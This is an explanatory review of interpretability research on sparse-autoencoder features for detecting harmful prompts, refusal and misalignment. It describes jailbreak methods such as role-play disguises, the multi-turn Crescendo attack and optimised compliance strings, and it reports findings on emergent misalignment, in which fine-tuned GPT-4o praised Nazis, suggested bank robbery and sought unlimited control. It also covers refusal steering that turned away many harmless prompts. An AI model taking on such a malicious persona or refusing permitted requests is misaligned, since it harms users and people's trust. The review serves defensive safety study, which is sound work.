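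Topic and refusal can still be closely linked inside a model. A 2025 study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread traced how a Claude model refused an indirect question about bombs. Features for bombs and weapons activated features for harmful requests and refusals, which then promoted the first word of the refusal. (Sonnet, too, has a general harm feature that contributes to refusals.)

### DeepMind's test of harmful intent

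In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of whether SAE features can detect harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had worked extensively on SAEs and wanted to know whether the features could compete with simpler methods on a practical task.

They expected this task to suit SAEs. An ordinary linear probe can use every dimension of the residual stream, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts in its training data. A sparse probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to do so, and so should work better on new data.

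They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test. The training and validation prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and questions. The out-of-distribution prompts came from AdvBench (another collection of harmful requests), a benchmark of harmless prompts that look toxic, and an internal set of chat data.

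The team then made both kinds of prompt harder to classify:

- They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to make a model comply with something it would otherwise refuse. Most of these were role-play scenarios. The training data contained four jailbreaks, and the out-of-distribution data contained two different ones.
- They made some harmful-looking prompts harmless by asking for something other than compliance. In training, the model had to count the words in a request or ignore it as one item in a list. In the out-of-distribution test, it had to repeat the request in capital letters or suggest synonyms for its main words.

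A disguised request kept the label "harmful" even when the jailbreak got Gemma to comply. A detector of refusals should therefore fail on the successful jailbreaks, and a detector of dangerous words should fail on the harmless prompts.

### What AUROC measures

Smith and colleagues evaluated the detectors by AUROC, which here is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. For example, if three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in every one of the nine possible pairs except 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

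AUROC measures how well a detector ranks harmful messages above harmless ones, regardless of the alarm's threshold. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when harmful messages are rare. For example, a detector that ranks every harmful message above 99.9% of harmless ones has an AUROC of 0.999. If 100 messages in a million are harmful, a threshold low enough to catch them all would also flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

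### Results

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. The sparse probes were not.

| Detector | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Could not fit them | Worse than the linear probe | Worse, though the best feature sometimes came close |
| About 20 SAE features | Fitted them | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
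| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.001 lower | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |

The sparse probes matched the linear probe on familiar data but did worse on new data, where the team had predicted they would do better.

The reconstruction result helps explain why. This probe could use the whole reconstructed vector, so a shortage of features cannot account for its lower score. The SAE must have left useful information in its error term. If the difference of 0.048 is in AUROC, the share of pairs the probe ranked wrongly rose from about one in a thousand to about one in twenty. The loss was tiny on familiar prompts, so testing only on those would not have revealed the problem.

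The SAE's training text also made a difference. DeepMind had trained its public SAEs for the chat model on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's replies. Fine-tuning them on real chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs only on chat data did no better, and neither did adding the probe's prompts to the fine-tuning data.

### Possible explanations and DeepMind's decision

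Smith and colleagues suggest four reasons why the sparse probes did worse:

1. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help a sparse probe much.
2. It may be a simple combination, but the SAE may have learned the basic concepts imprecisely.
3. The dictionary may lack some of the relevant concepts.
4. The SAE may represent accidental patterns in the data just as well as the real signs of harmful intent, so that a sparse probe is no less likely to use them.

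They suspect a mixture of these. Better training might repair imprecise or missing features, but it could not simplify a complicated concept. They also consider whether "harmful intent" is too vague and depends too much on the values of whoever labels the data. If so, it is surprising that the linear probe generalised so well.

The team decided to cut back its fundamental research on SAEs, citing negative results from its own work and from other groups. It speculated that the field had over-invested in the method. It planned to work instead on model diffing, on models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive, and on models that reason before answering. It still expected SAEs to help with exploring unexplained failures.

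*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) followed up on DeepMind's finding by changing the SAE's training objective. The change substantially improved SAE probes on out-of-distribution data, but probes on the original activations still did better.

### A comparison on 113 datasets

Harmful intent might be a bad subject for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., ICML 2025) tested this possibility on Gemma 2 9B with 113 classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies are not fully independent, because DeepMind researchers Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda took part in both.

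The comparison simulates the choice an engineer would face. For each task, the researchers trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on the model's activations, picked the one that did best on validation data, and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the procedure, counting any increase in the test score as the SAE's contribution.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. For mislabelled data, the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with a standard linear probe (logistic regression), and the SAE probe again had no advantage.

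They also tried eight tasks in which the test data differed in kind from the training data, and logistic regression usually generalised better. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature labelled as mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, and it never fired on the French phrase.

Some features respond to the same concept in several languages, as Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature does, but a feature's label doesn't guarantee that it will. Removing irrelevant features from the probes helped only a little. The larger problem was that relevant features stopped working on the new data.

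### Detecting misuse of biology

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a more favourable result in 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, they trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons. They used Claude 3 Sonnet and a smaller model, and trained the SAEs on extra biology text to cover the subject in more detail.

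The researchers took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, a method called max-pooling, instead of reading the features only at the last token. With this method, the features did as well as the original activations or slightly better on synthetic prompts, but slightly worse on prompts written by people. The features had their clearest advantage on prompts in other languages or in encodings such as base64, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.90 for the original activations.

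That last result comes from an out-of-distribution test and is the opposite of DeepMind's. Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat their findings like preliminary experiments a colleague might describe at a lab meeting. Even so, the difference has several possible explanations.

One is the baseline. Bricken and colleagues also max-pooled the original activations, taking the highest value of each dimension across the prompt. This makes sense for features, each of which should mean something by itself, but a single dimension of the residual stream usually doesn't. Kantamneni and colleagues found that max-pooling raw activations worked poorly, and tried a probe that learns which tokens to consult:

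$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{v}), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{q}}}{\sum_u e^{\mathbf{x}_u \cdot \mathbf{q}}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activation vector at token *t*. The learned vector **q** determines each token's weight, and **v** is the direction the probe detects.

In their tests, SAE probes that used only the last token beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. SAE probes that used max-pooling across tokens won on 19.6%, but this fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt. So part of the apparent advantage of features came from using more of the text.

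The subject may also matter, because information about biology can be spread over a long prompt, but max-pooling helped only slightly in DeepMind's test. DeepMind's team suspects that Gemma gathers the evidence of harmful intent at the marker that closes the user's turn, where any probe can read it. Anthropic's extra biology text may also have given its SAEs better features for the task. Anthropic's work covered one narrow subject, and SAE probes performed best on a few of the 113 datasets.

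### Refusal features and disguised requests

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, report a much larger advantage for features. They found a few features that influence refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, then trained one probe on these features and another on the model's full activations, using openly harmful requests and harmless ones. They tested both probes on new undisguised requests and on disguised harmful requests that the model had complied with.

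The probe on refusal features averaged 0.86 in Gemma and 0.75 in Llama, while the ordinary probe averaged 0.68 and 0.51. These results are not directly comparable with DeepMind's, which they seem to contradict, because the two studies count different answers as correct. Yeo and colleagues write that a probe that had captured refusal should classify the successfully disguised requests as *harmless*. In Gemma, their control probe scored 0 on open requests and 1 on disguised ones, as would a probe that classified everything as harmless, which confirms that they scored the test this way.

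Subtracting each score on disguised requests from 1 therefore gives the share that the probe called harmful.

| Model | Probe | Score on open requests | Score on disguised requests | Disguised requests called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | All activations | 0.85 | 0.52 | 48% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal features | 0.88 | 0.85 | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All activations | 0.97 | 0.03 | 97% |
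| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal features | 0.83 | 0.66 | 34% |

The ranking is reversed for a company that wants to catch disguised attacks. Llama's ordinary probe, which scored 0.03, recognised 97% of the disguised requests as harmful, while the probe on refusal features missed about two-thirds of them. The test doesn't include disguised harmless requests, so we can't tell from it how many false alarms the ordinary probe would raise. But the result is compatible with DeepMind's finding that linear probes are better at detecting harmful intent. Yeo and colleagues add evidence that refusal features can predict whether a jailbreak will work, which is useful for understanding jailbreaks.

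### How far to trust the linear probe

DeepMind's figure of 0.999 is also unusually good for a linear probe. Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of seven open models, using one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless requests for each classifier. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but they detected between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, which was not in their training data.

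To find out what the classifiers had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful part of each request but kept its structure, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The classifiers still labeled between 63% and 92% of these requests harmful. They also often flagged harmless uses of alarming words, such as "killing" a computer process. They had evidently learned patterns of phrasing and vocabulary.

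DeepMind's training data included disguised requests and harmless prompts full of alarming words, so its probe could not succeed on vocabulary alone. The measures also differ, because accuracy depends on a threshold and DeepMind's AUROC does not. A probe may have a high AUROC but miss every harmful prompt in practice if it gives all unfamiliar prompts low scores while still ranking the harmful ones above the harmless ones.

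*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts to test a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B. The probe had an AUROC of 0.996 when its training data included prompts from every dataset, but 0.912 when it was tested on a dataset excluded entirely from training.

A probe on SAE features scored 0.838 under the stricter condition. Fomin took the SAE features from layer 27 and the original activations from layer 31. This difference is unlikely to explain the gap, because the probe on the original activations was slightly more accurate at layer 27 than at layer 31. Across these studies, linear probes lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar data, and SAE probes generally lose more.

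### Marks and Nanda on what the test shows

DeepMind's results led to an argument about whether a sparse probe is a fair test of an SAE. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers, wrote that people had hoped SAEs would find unknown concepts, represent them crisply, and break down a model's activity completely. Nanda argued that a crisp and complete breakdown should have done better at detecting harmful intent.

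Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that sparse probing does not test whether features are crisp or complete. Even if an SAE divided the activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a probe using a few of them might generalise no better than an ordinary one. In Marks's view, the experiment tested the broader idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. If that idea is wrong, the result counts against interpretability research in general rather than SAEs in particular.

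Nanda answered that the decision to cut back rested on more than this experiment. SAEs had also failed on other practical tasks, researchers had found defects such as feature absorption and low sensitivity, and the few successes seemed contrived. Nanda argued that people need to detect harmful intent, so if linear probes can do it and SAEs cannot, "that is still a knock against SAEs". Nanda would have accepted a slightly lower score from SAEs, but thought a large gap meant the SAE had not found the right concepts.

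Marks is right that, with sparse probes, a concept may need many features, however good each one is. But that argument does not apply to two of the other results. The probe on the reconstruction was not sparse, so its lower score is direct evidence that the SAE was incomplete. The living-room feature did not activate on French text, which is evidence that a feature can be narrower than its label. These results count against the SAEs that the researchers used, though better ones might avoid both faults.

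Marks also proposed a fairer test, in which a person reads the labels and decides which features a classifier may use. This would draw on people's understanding of the features, whereas DeepMind mostly used statistics to choose features for its sparse probes. Marks thinks such methods will matter most when nobody can collect data that separate the concept of interest from a misleading one. For example, if a model and its user nearly always believe the same things, it may be hard to tell whether the model is reporting its own beliefs or the user's.

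Another commenter pointed out that a model's concept of harm may differ slightly from a benchmark's. An SAE that captured the model's concept would score worse on the benchmark than a probe trained on its labels, but might better predict what the model does. The commenter suggested testing whether features predict refusals. Yeo and colleagues published results close to such a test later in 2025, and the features did well.

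### Finding flaws in datasets

The groups agree that SAE features are useful for finding mistakes in data. When DeepMind's team looked for features that separated the harmful prompts in HarmBench from the harmless ones in Alpaca, one of the best appeared to fire on question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, and only the harmless set contained questions. A probe could therefore have scored well by detecting questions rather than harm.

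The team removed this and other accidental differences before running the main comparison. Removing them also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts, so the published scores slightly understate the SAE's contribution.

Bricken and colleagues found a similar flaw in their biology data. Their classifier treated one feature as a sign of harmlessness, but that feature fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word limits and italics. When the researchers added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both classifiers, including the one that used no SAE, classified almost all of them as harmless. Additions based on the original activations were much less effective, so the feature helped the researchers find a weakness that was harder to find without it.

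Fomin measured how many of a classifier's most important features are shortcuts of this kind. For each feature *j*, the measure compares its weight in the full classifier, $w_j$, with its weight when dataset *i* is missing from the training data:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a feature's weight is 2 in the full classifier but 0.2 without a collection of office emails, then *r* is at most 0.1, and the feature probably helps to recognise those emails more than attacks. By this measure, between 28% and 44% of the top features were shortcuts.

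Finding flaws in a dataset does not always require an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that fired on punctuation and distinguished human from AI writing, because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop. They later found the same flaw by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and seeing where it responded most strongly. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the study's two lead researchers, says the search was still considerably easier with SAE features, for which public tools and labels already exist. It adds that an ordinary probe would probably miss a flaw that was only the second or third most useful clue in the data.

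## Features for refusal

Templeton and colleagues studied how Sonnet gets from recognising a harmful request to declining it. They asked it how to synthesise methamphetamine, let the reply begin with "I", and computed how much each feature contributed to the next word, "cannot".

The feature with the largest attribution was a general harm feature, not a refusal feature. It fires on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. So at Sonnet's middle layer, the harmfulness of the request contributed most to the model saying "cannot", and later layers presumably turned that into a refusal.

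This is one prompt, and attribution is only an estimate. The dictionary, trained without chat data, may also have lacked a good refusal feature.

### From harm to refusal

Yeo and colleagues studied the same two steps in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they used attribution to find the features that contributed most to a refusal. They called the features found in all seven categories refusal features, and there were seven in Gemma and ten in Llama. They called the rest harm features because these varied with the subject of the request.

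They then turned the harm features down and measured how much of the refusal features' activity disappeared:

$$\text{suppression} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here *A* is the activity of the refusal features at the end of the user's message, where it peaks. For comparison, they did the same with a random set of 100 times as many features. They also recorded how much the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal, fell.

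| Model | Suppression, harm features | Suppression, random features | Fall in probability of "I", harm features | Fall in probability of "I", random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

So the harm features at least partly drive the refusal features. About half of the refusal features' activity remained, possibly because the lists missed some harm features or because refusal also has other causes. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that their short lists may leave out relevant features.

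The evidence for the causal link between the two groups is stronger than the evidence for their names. A feature like the one in Sonnet that fires on drugs, theft and violence could easily appear on all seven lists and be counted as a refusal feature. Some of the shared features have labels about compliance and approval, which supports calling them refusal features, but Yeo and colleagues say that not all of their features are easy to interpret.

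The distinction helps to explain why some disguised requests succeed. Yeo and colleagues compared disguised requests that the models had answered with plainly worded versions that they had refused. In Llama, the refusal features were 40% less active on the disguised versions, but the harm features were only 10% less active. Llama apparently still represented the harm but did not refuse, which fits the earlier finding that an ordinary probe on its activations could identify nearly all such requests. In Gemma, the refusal features were 73% less active and the harm features 49% less active.

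### One feature as a safeguard

An obvious use for a refusal feature is to hold it at a high value, so that the model refuses more often. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model that had already been through extensive safety training. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after the sixth layer, then chose a feature as follows:

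1. They asked Phi-3 Mini for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, which it refused to write. Fewer than 100 features fired on two or more tokens of the refusal.
2. They clamped these candidates one at a time and ran the model on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts that includes many disguised ones.
3. They kept feature 22373, which raised refusals of unsafe prompts most strongly and consistently.

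The main test used clamps at activation values of 10 and 12, whereas the clamps on Sonnet were multiples of a feature's maximum activation. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Measure | No steering | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58% | 91% | 96% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6% | 41% | 68% |
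| MMLU accuracy | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 83% | 70% | 36% |

The first row is impressive for a feature chosen from a single refusal about petrol bombs, since WildGuard also covers privacy, misinformation and abusive language. But the over-refusal would be hard to live with. If 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe, a clamp at 10 would stop about three more of them and turn away about 340 more harmless ones. (Ordinary users might fare somewhat better than this, because some of WildGuard's safe prompts imitate the style of a jailbreak.)

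O'Brien and colleagues also tested the clamps against Crescendo, an attack that begins with innocent questions and approaches the harmful request over several turns. Averaged over five topics, the attack succeeded 56% of the time without steering, 43% with the clamp at 10 and 33% with the clamp at 12. A system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering lowered the success rate to 29% and left MMLU and GSM8K scores almost unchanged.

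The feature came from a refusal about Molotov cocktails, which were also one of the five topics. Steering had its largest advantage on that topic, where the attack succeeded 45% of the time with the clamp at 12 and 97% of the time with the system prompt. On the other four topics, the attack succeeded an average of 29% of the time with the clamp and 13% with the system prompt, so the overall average makes the clamp look more effective than it was on those four.

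The system prompt, however, raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts only to 70%. It also led the model to refuse 55% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which merely sound dangerous (such as a question about how to kill a Python process), compared with 46% for the clamp at 12.

A gentler intervention did better against another kind of attack, in which a program searches for a string of text that makes the model comply. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped feature 22373 and a second refusal feature at 4, the attack's success rate fell from 54% to 13%. MMLU accuracy fell only to 66%, and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly. This is the paper's most promising result, but the program optimised its strings against the unsteered model. An attacker who could run the steered model might find strings that work despite the clamp.

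### Wrong answers to harmless questions

Clamping feature 22373, which is labeled as a refusal feature, lowered Phi-3 Mini's score on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. If the feature controlled only refusal, the score could have fallen only because the model declined to answer. O'Brien and colleagues checked the answers for refusals and found none. The model was attempting the problems and getting them wrong, so clamping the feature affected more than refusal.

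Guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, which has four options per question, so the clamp at 12 removed about three-quarters of the model's margin over guessing. The model chose option C far more often than any other, and accuracy fell in every group of subjects, including those unrelated to danger.

The clamp must therefore disturb something that the model uses for arithmetic and factual recall. The feature may normally contribute to these tasks, in which case "refusal" describes only part of what it does. Alternatively, its direction may overlap with other directions the model uses for these tasks, as the refusal and code error directions overlapped in the worked example with three features. It is also possible that a change this large does damage whatever its direction.

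To help separate these possibilities, O'Brien and colleagues clamped feature 216, which makes the model talk about Western philosophy. This feature had also fired during the Molotov refusal. Accuracy fell at least as much as it had with the refusal feature. In one answer, the steered model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. They conclude that the losses come from feature steering in general, not from a conflict between safety and ability.

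That seems right, and it makes the lost accuracy weaker evidence about feature 22373. Still, someone who knew only the feature's label would not have predicted the model's arithmetic mistakes. The problem also occurs in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering with a refusal feature raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 60% to 80%, but also raised refusals of safe ones from 3% to 12% and lowered MMLU accuracy from 68% to 59%.

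### Counting refusals in Qwen3

In June 2026, He and colleagues used their new dictionaries to steer two Qwen3 chat models towards refusal. They followed a similar method, starting from one refused request, this time about hacking. The table gives the refusal rates for the larger model, Qwen3-4B. The mixed set combines ordinary instructions with harmful requests from several collections.

| Prompts | Safe, no steering | Safe, steered | Unsafe, no steering | Unsafe, steered |
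|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 3% | 52% | 69% | 95% |
| WildGuard | 4% | 31% | 41% | 55% |
| Mixed set | 1% | 29% | 76% | 93% |

In all three collections, steering added more refusals of safe prompts than of unsafe ones. The smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, did better on XSTest, where steering raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 60% to 76% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 10%.

These rates depend on a crude score. He and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" or "I can't". This rule would count "I can't recommend this museum highly enough" as a refusal but miss "That would be illegal, and I won't help". A feature that only made the model more apologetic would also raise the score.

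The score, which is based on a search for phrases, also cannot distinguish a helpful reply from a broken one. When the researchers steered with a random feature as a control, the score fell close to zero even on unsafe prompts. The same happened when they steered too strongly with the refusal feature. They attribute both results to disruption of the model, which is plausible, but the score cannot confirm it.

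### Refusals and broken replies

In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) counted broken replies separately. They wrote 900 harmful requests wrapped in plausible tasks and revised them until Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which has had no chat training, complied with most. They then compared several kinds of steering, including their adaptation of O'Brien and colleagues' method.

| Steering | Harmful reply | Clear refusal | Other safe reply | Broken text |
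|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Refusal features turned up (adapted from O'Brien and colleagues) | 65.0% | 2.3% | 13.7% | 19.0% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| REINS, applied only to flagged prompts | 26.7% | 62.7% | 8.3% | 2.3% |

Turning up refusal features made harmful replies considerably rarer, but much of that drop came from replies that were broken text, and clear refusals also became slightly rarer. Counting only harmful replies therefore overstates how much safer the model became. The comparison may be a little unfair to the older method, which O'Brien and colleagues designed for chat models that could already refuse.

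REINS strengthens refusal features and weakens the features that support the harmful reply the model has started to write. Ding and colleagues argue that a refusal signal alone is often too weak while those features remain strong. But applying REINS to every prompt lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 50.0% to 45.4%.

They therefore added a gate that compares the features active on a prompt with the average pattern for harmful prompts and allows steering only if the two match closely. MMLU-Pro accuracy returned to 49.9%, and the rate of harmful replies barely changed.

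The gate must have flagged nearly all the harmful prompts, or harmful replies would have become more common again. A company with a detector that good could send a standard refusal to every flagged prompt instead of steering the model. This would presumably have stopped most of the 26.7% of harmful replies that still got through.

### Many kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, exceed their abilities or treat them as human. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 such categories in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. For each category, they computed a direction from the difference in average activations between prompts that call for a refusal and harmless prompts. The directions differed clearly, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6.

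Researchers found a small core of SAE features shared by all the refusal categories, and a larger number specific to particular styles or subjects, such as curt replies of "I don't understand" or legal disclaimers. The labeller described some of the shared features in terms of harm when the examples came from one dataset, and in terms of the model's limitations when they came from another. A label such as "harmful request" may therefore reflect the examples the labeller saw as much as the feature itself.

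Joad and colleagues then steered Gemma 2 9B and a Llama model with the ten best features for each category. They tested each model on 200 prompts, half of which called for a refusal, chosen so that the unsteered model was right exactly half the time. Steering made Gemma refuse most of the harmful prompts and nearly as many of the harmless ones, so its accuracy was between 50% and 56%. In Llama, steering with the features for refusing to assist with crime gave lower accuracy than no steering, because the model refused 98% of the harmless prompts but only 59% of the harmful ones.

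The features thus made the models more likely to refuse but no better at choosing when to. The categories differed mainly in how the steered models worded their refusals. Joad and colleagues also cite a study that found that some refusal features stay inactive unless earlier ones are suppressed, another sign that refusal doesn't depend on any single feature.

### The feature that writes the opening word

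Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, decomposed one refusal direction in more detail. The refusals studied were Qwen3-1.7B's admissions of ignorance. When asked about events after its training data ended, the model often replied with a sentence beginning "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Nobody has tested whether the same features are involved when the model refuses harmful requests.

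Kazei searched a public dictionary of 32,768 features at the model's last layer for those that distinguish refusals from wrong answers. The direction separating the two consisted mostly of features for speaking style.

| Feature | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 4314 | Hedging about the present moment |
| 17077 | Deferential, official language |
| 14361 | Polite phrasing |
| 2191 | The opening word of a refusal, usually "As" |
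| 16612 | "Please" |
| 8875 | The first person |
| 14034 | Apology |

Only feature 2191 makes the model open its reply with a refusal word. Kazei took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and pushed the model's activations along this feature's direction just before the first word of the reply. With a strong enough push, the most likely first word became a refusal opener for all 30 questions. The apology feature fires on 97% of refusals, but the refusals contain no apologies, and pushing along its direction never made a reply open with "Sorry".

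Even feature 2191 is a poor predictor of refusal. It fired before all 147 refusals, but also before 49% of the 402 wrong answers. The model refused only about 43% of the questions in these two groups on which the feature fired.

Writing the opening word does not ensure a refusal either. Only about a third of the replies that Kazei forced to begin this way became full refusals. The others continued with something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. When Kazei supplied the opening word without changing the activations, about the same share became refusals. The feature apparently selects a word, and the model then continues from that word as it would in any other text.

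The test used only 30 questions. The dictionary, which Qwen's developers had trained on the base model, captured only about half of the variance in the chat model's activations. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about experiments that measure refusal by its wording. Templeton and colleagues traced the word "cannot", and He and colleagues searched for stock phrases. Yeo and colleagues measured the probability of "I", but they also used a classifier to judge whole replies when testing whether their features control refusal, so their account depends less on how a refusal begins.

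## Features for good and bad characters in GPT-4o

OpenAI found its best-known features in a search that began with an unexplained change in a model's behaviour, whereas researchers found most of the features described so far by choosing a concept and looking for a feature to match it.

Early in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o chat model on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then began to behave badly even on subjects unrelated to programming, such as by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. The training seems to have done more than strengthen something like Sonnet's insecure-code feature.

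In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025; ICLR 2026), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and looked for its cause. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

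The misalignment test used 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. A grader model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for malice, and answers that scored 4 or 5 counted as misaligned.

The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding it for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so they suspected that the training drew on something already in the model. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes described itself as playing another character, such as a "bad boy".

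### Model diffing, step by step

Wang and colleagues used model diffing to compare GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning. (Anthropic has made similar comparisons between training snapshots of Claude.) They worked in six steps:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version that had not yet had any chat training. It used the TopK design, with 64 features active at each token.
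2. They ran the original GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions on the 44 prompts, and averaged each feature's activity over all tokens outside the system message.
3. They ranked the features by how much their average activity rose after fine-tuning, using the mean rise across nine misaligned models.
4. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features, adding its direction at every token.
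5. For the 40 features that caused the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths and used the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They kept the ten most effective features.
6. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction to see whether misalignment fell.

The ranking in step 3 uses the difference

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\text{ after}} - \bar f_i^{\text{ before}}$$

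where $\bar f_i$ is feature *i*'s average activity. Each feature's number is its rank, so feature #10 had the tenth-largest rise. All ten of the final features could push GPT-4o towards misalignment, and could reduce it in the misaligned models when turned down.

| Feature | Label | Text that fires it |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech, dysfunctional relationships |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Satirical advice to do something reckless or unethical |
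| #31 | Sarcasm and satire | Reports of sarcastic remarks |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction, comic exchanges |
| #340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from many franchises |
| #401 | Miscellaneous narration | A mixture of genres |
| #249 | Understatement | Stories that play down something important |
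| #269 | Scathing review | Snarky reviews of entertainment and experiences |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue |

Six of the ten features rank below 100, so how much a feature rises is a poor guide to its effect. Its label is not a much better guide, since few people looking for the cause of malicious behaviour would have picked a feature for first-person prose.

### The toxic persona feature

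Feature #10 steered GPT-4o towards misalignment most strongly. In ordinary text, it fires mainly on quotations from morally dubious people. In one passage, two German prisoners of war joke about their attacks. Another passage reports on an Australian award for sexist remarks. The feature therefore also fires on text that criticizes such speech.

In chats, the feature fires on prompts that try to make the model play a character with no rules. Wang and colleagues used its peak activation to identify these prompts, with an AUROC of 0.96 against ordinary instructions and 0.93 against other kinds of jailbreak. The second result is good evidence for the word "persona" in the feature's label, because a feature for harmful requests in general would have been worse at distinguishing these prompts from other jailbreaks.

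When the researchers turned up feature #10 and offered GPT-4o one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. They describe the steered model as comically evil. Steering with #10 also made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas steering with #31, the sarcasm and satire feature, did produce factual errors.

Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned from its pretraining text to imitate many kinds of character. Wrong advice is more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic character, so strengthening such a character helps the model predict the fine-tuning answers. The character then affects replies on other subjects.

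They tested part of this by turning up feature #10 in the original GPT-4o. This made every set of wrong advice easier for the model to predict, and almost every set of correct advice harder. The result shows why training would strengthen the feature, but not that training does so directly. Soligo and colleagues help explain why the bad behaviour spreads in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). A model can learn to misbehave in only one field, but they found that general misalignment fits the training data better and is more robust to small changes.

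### Telling misaligned models from normal ones

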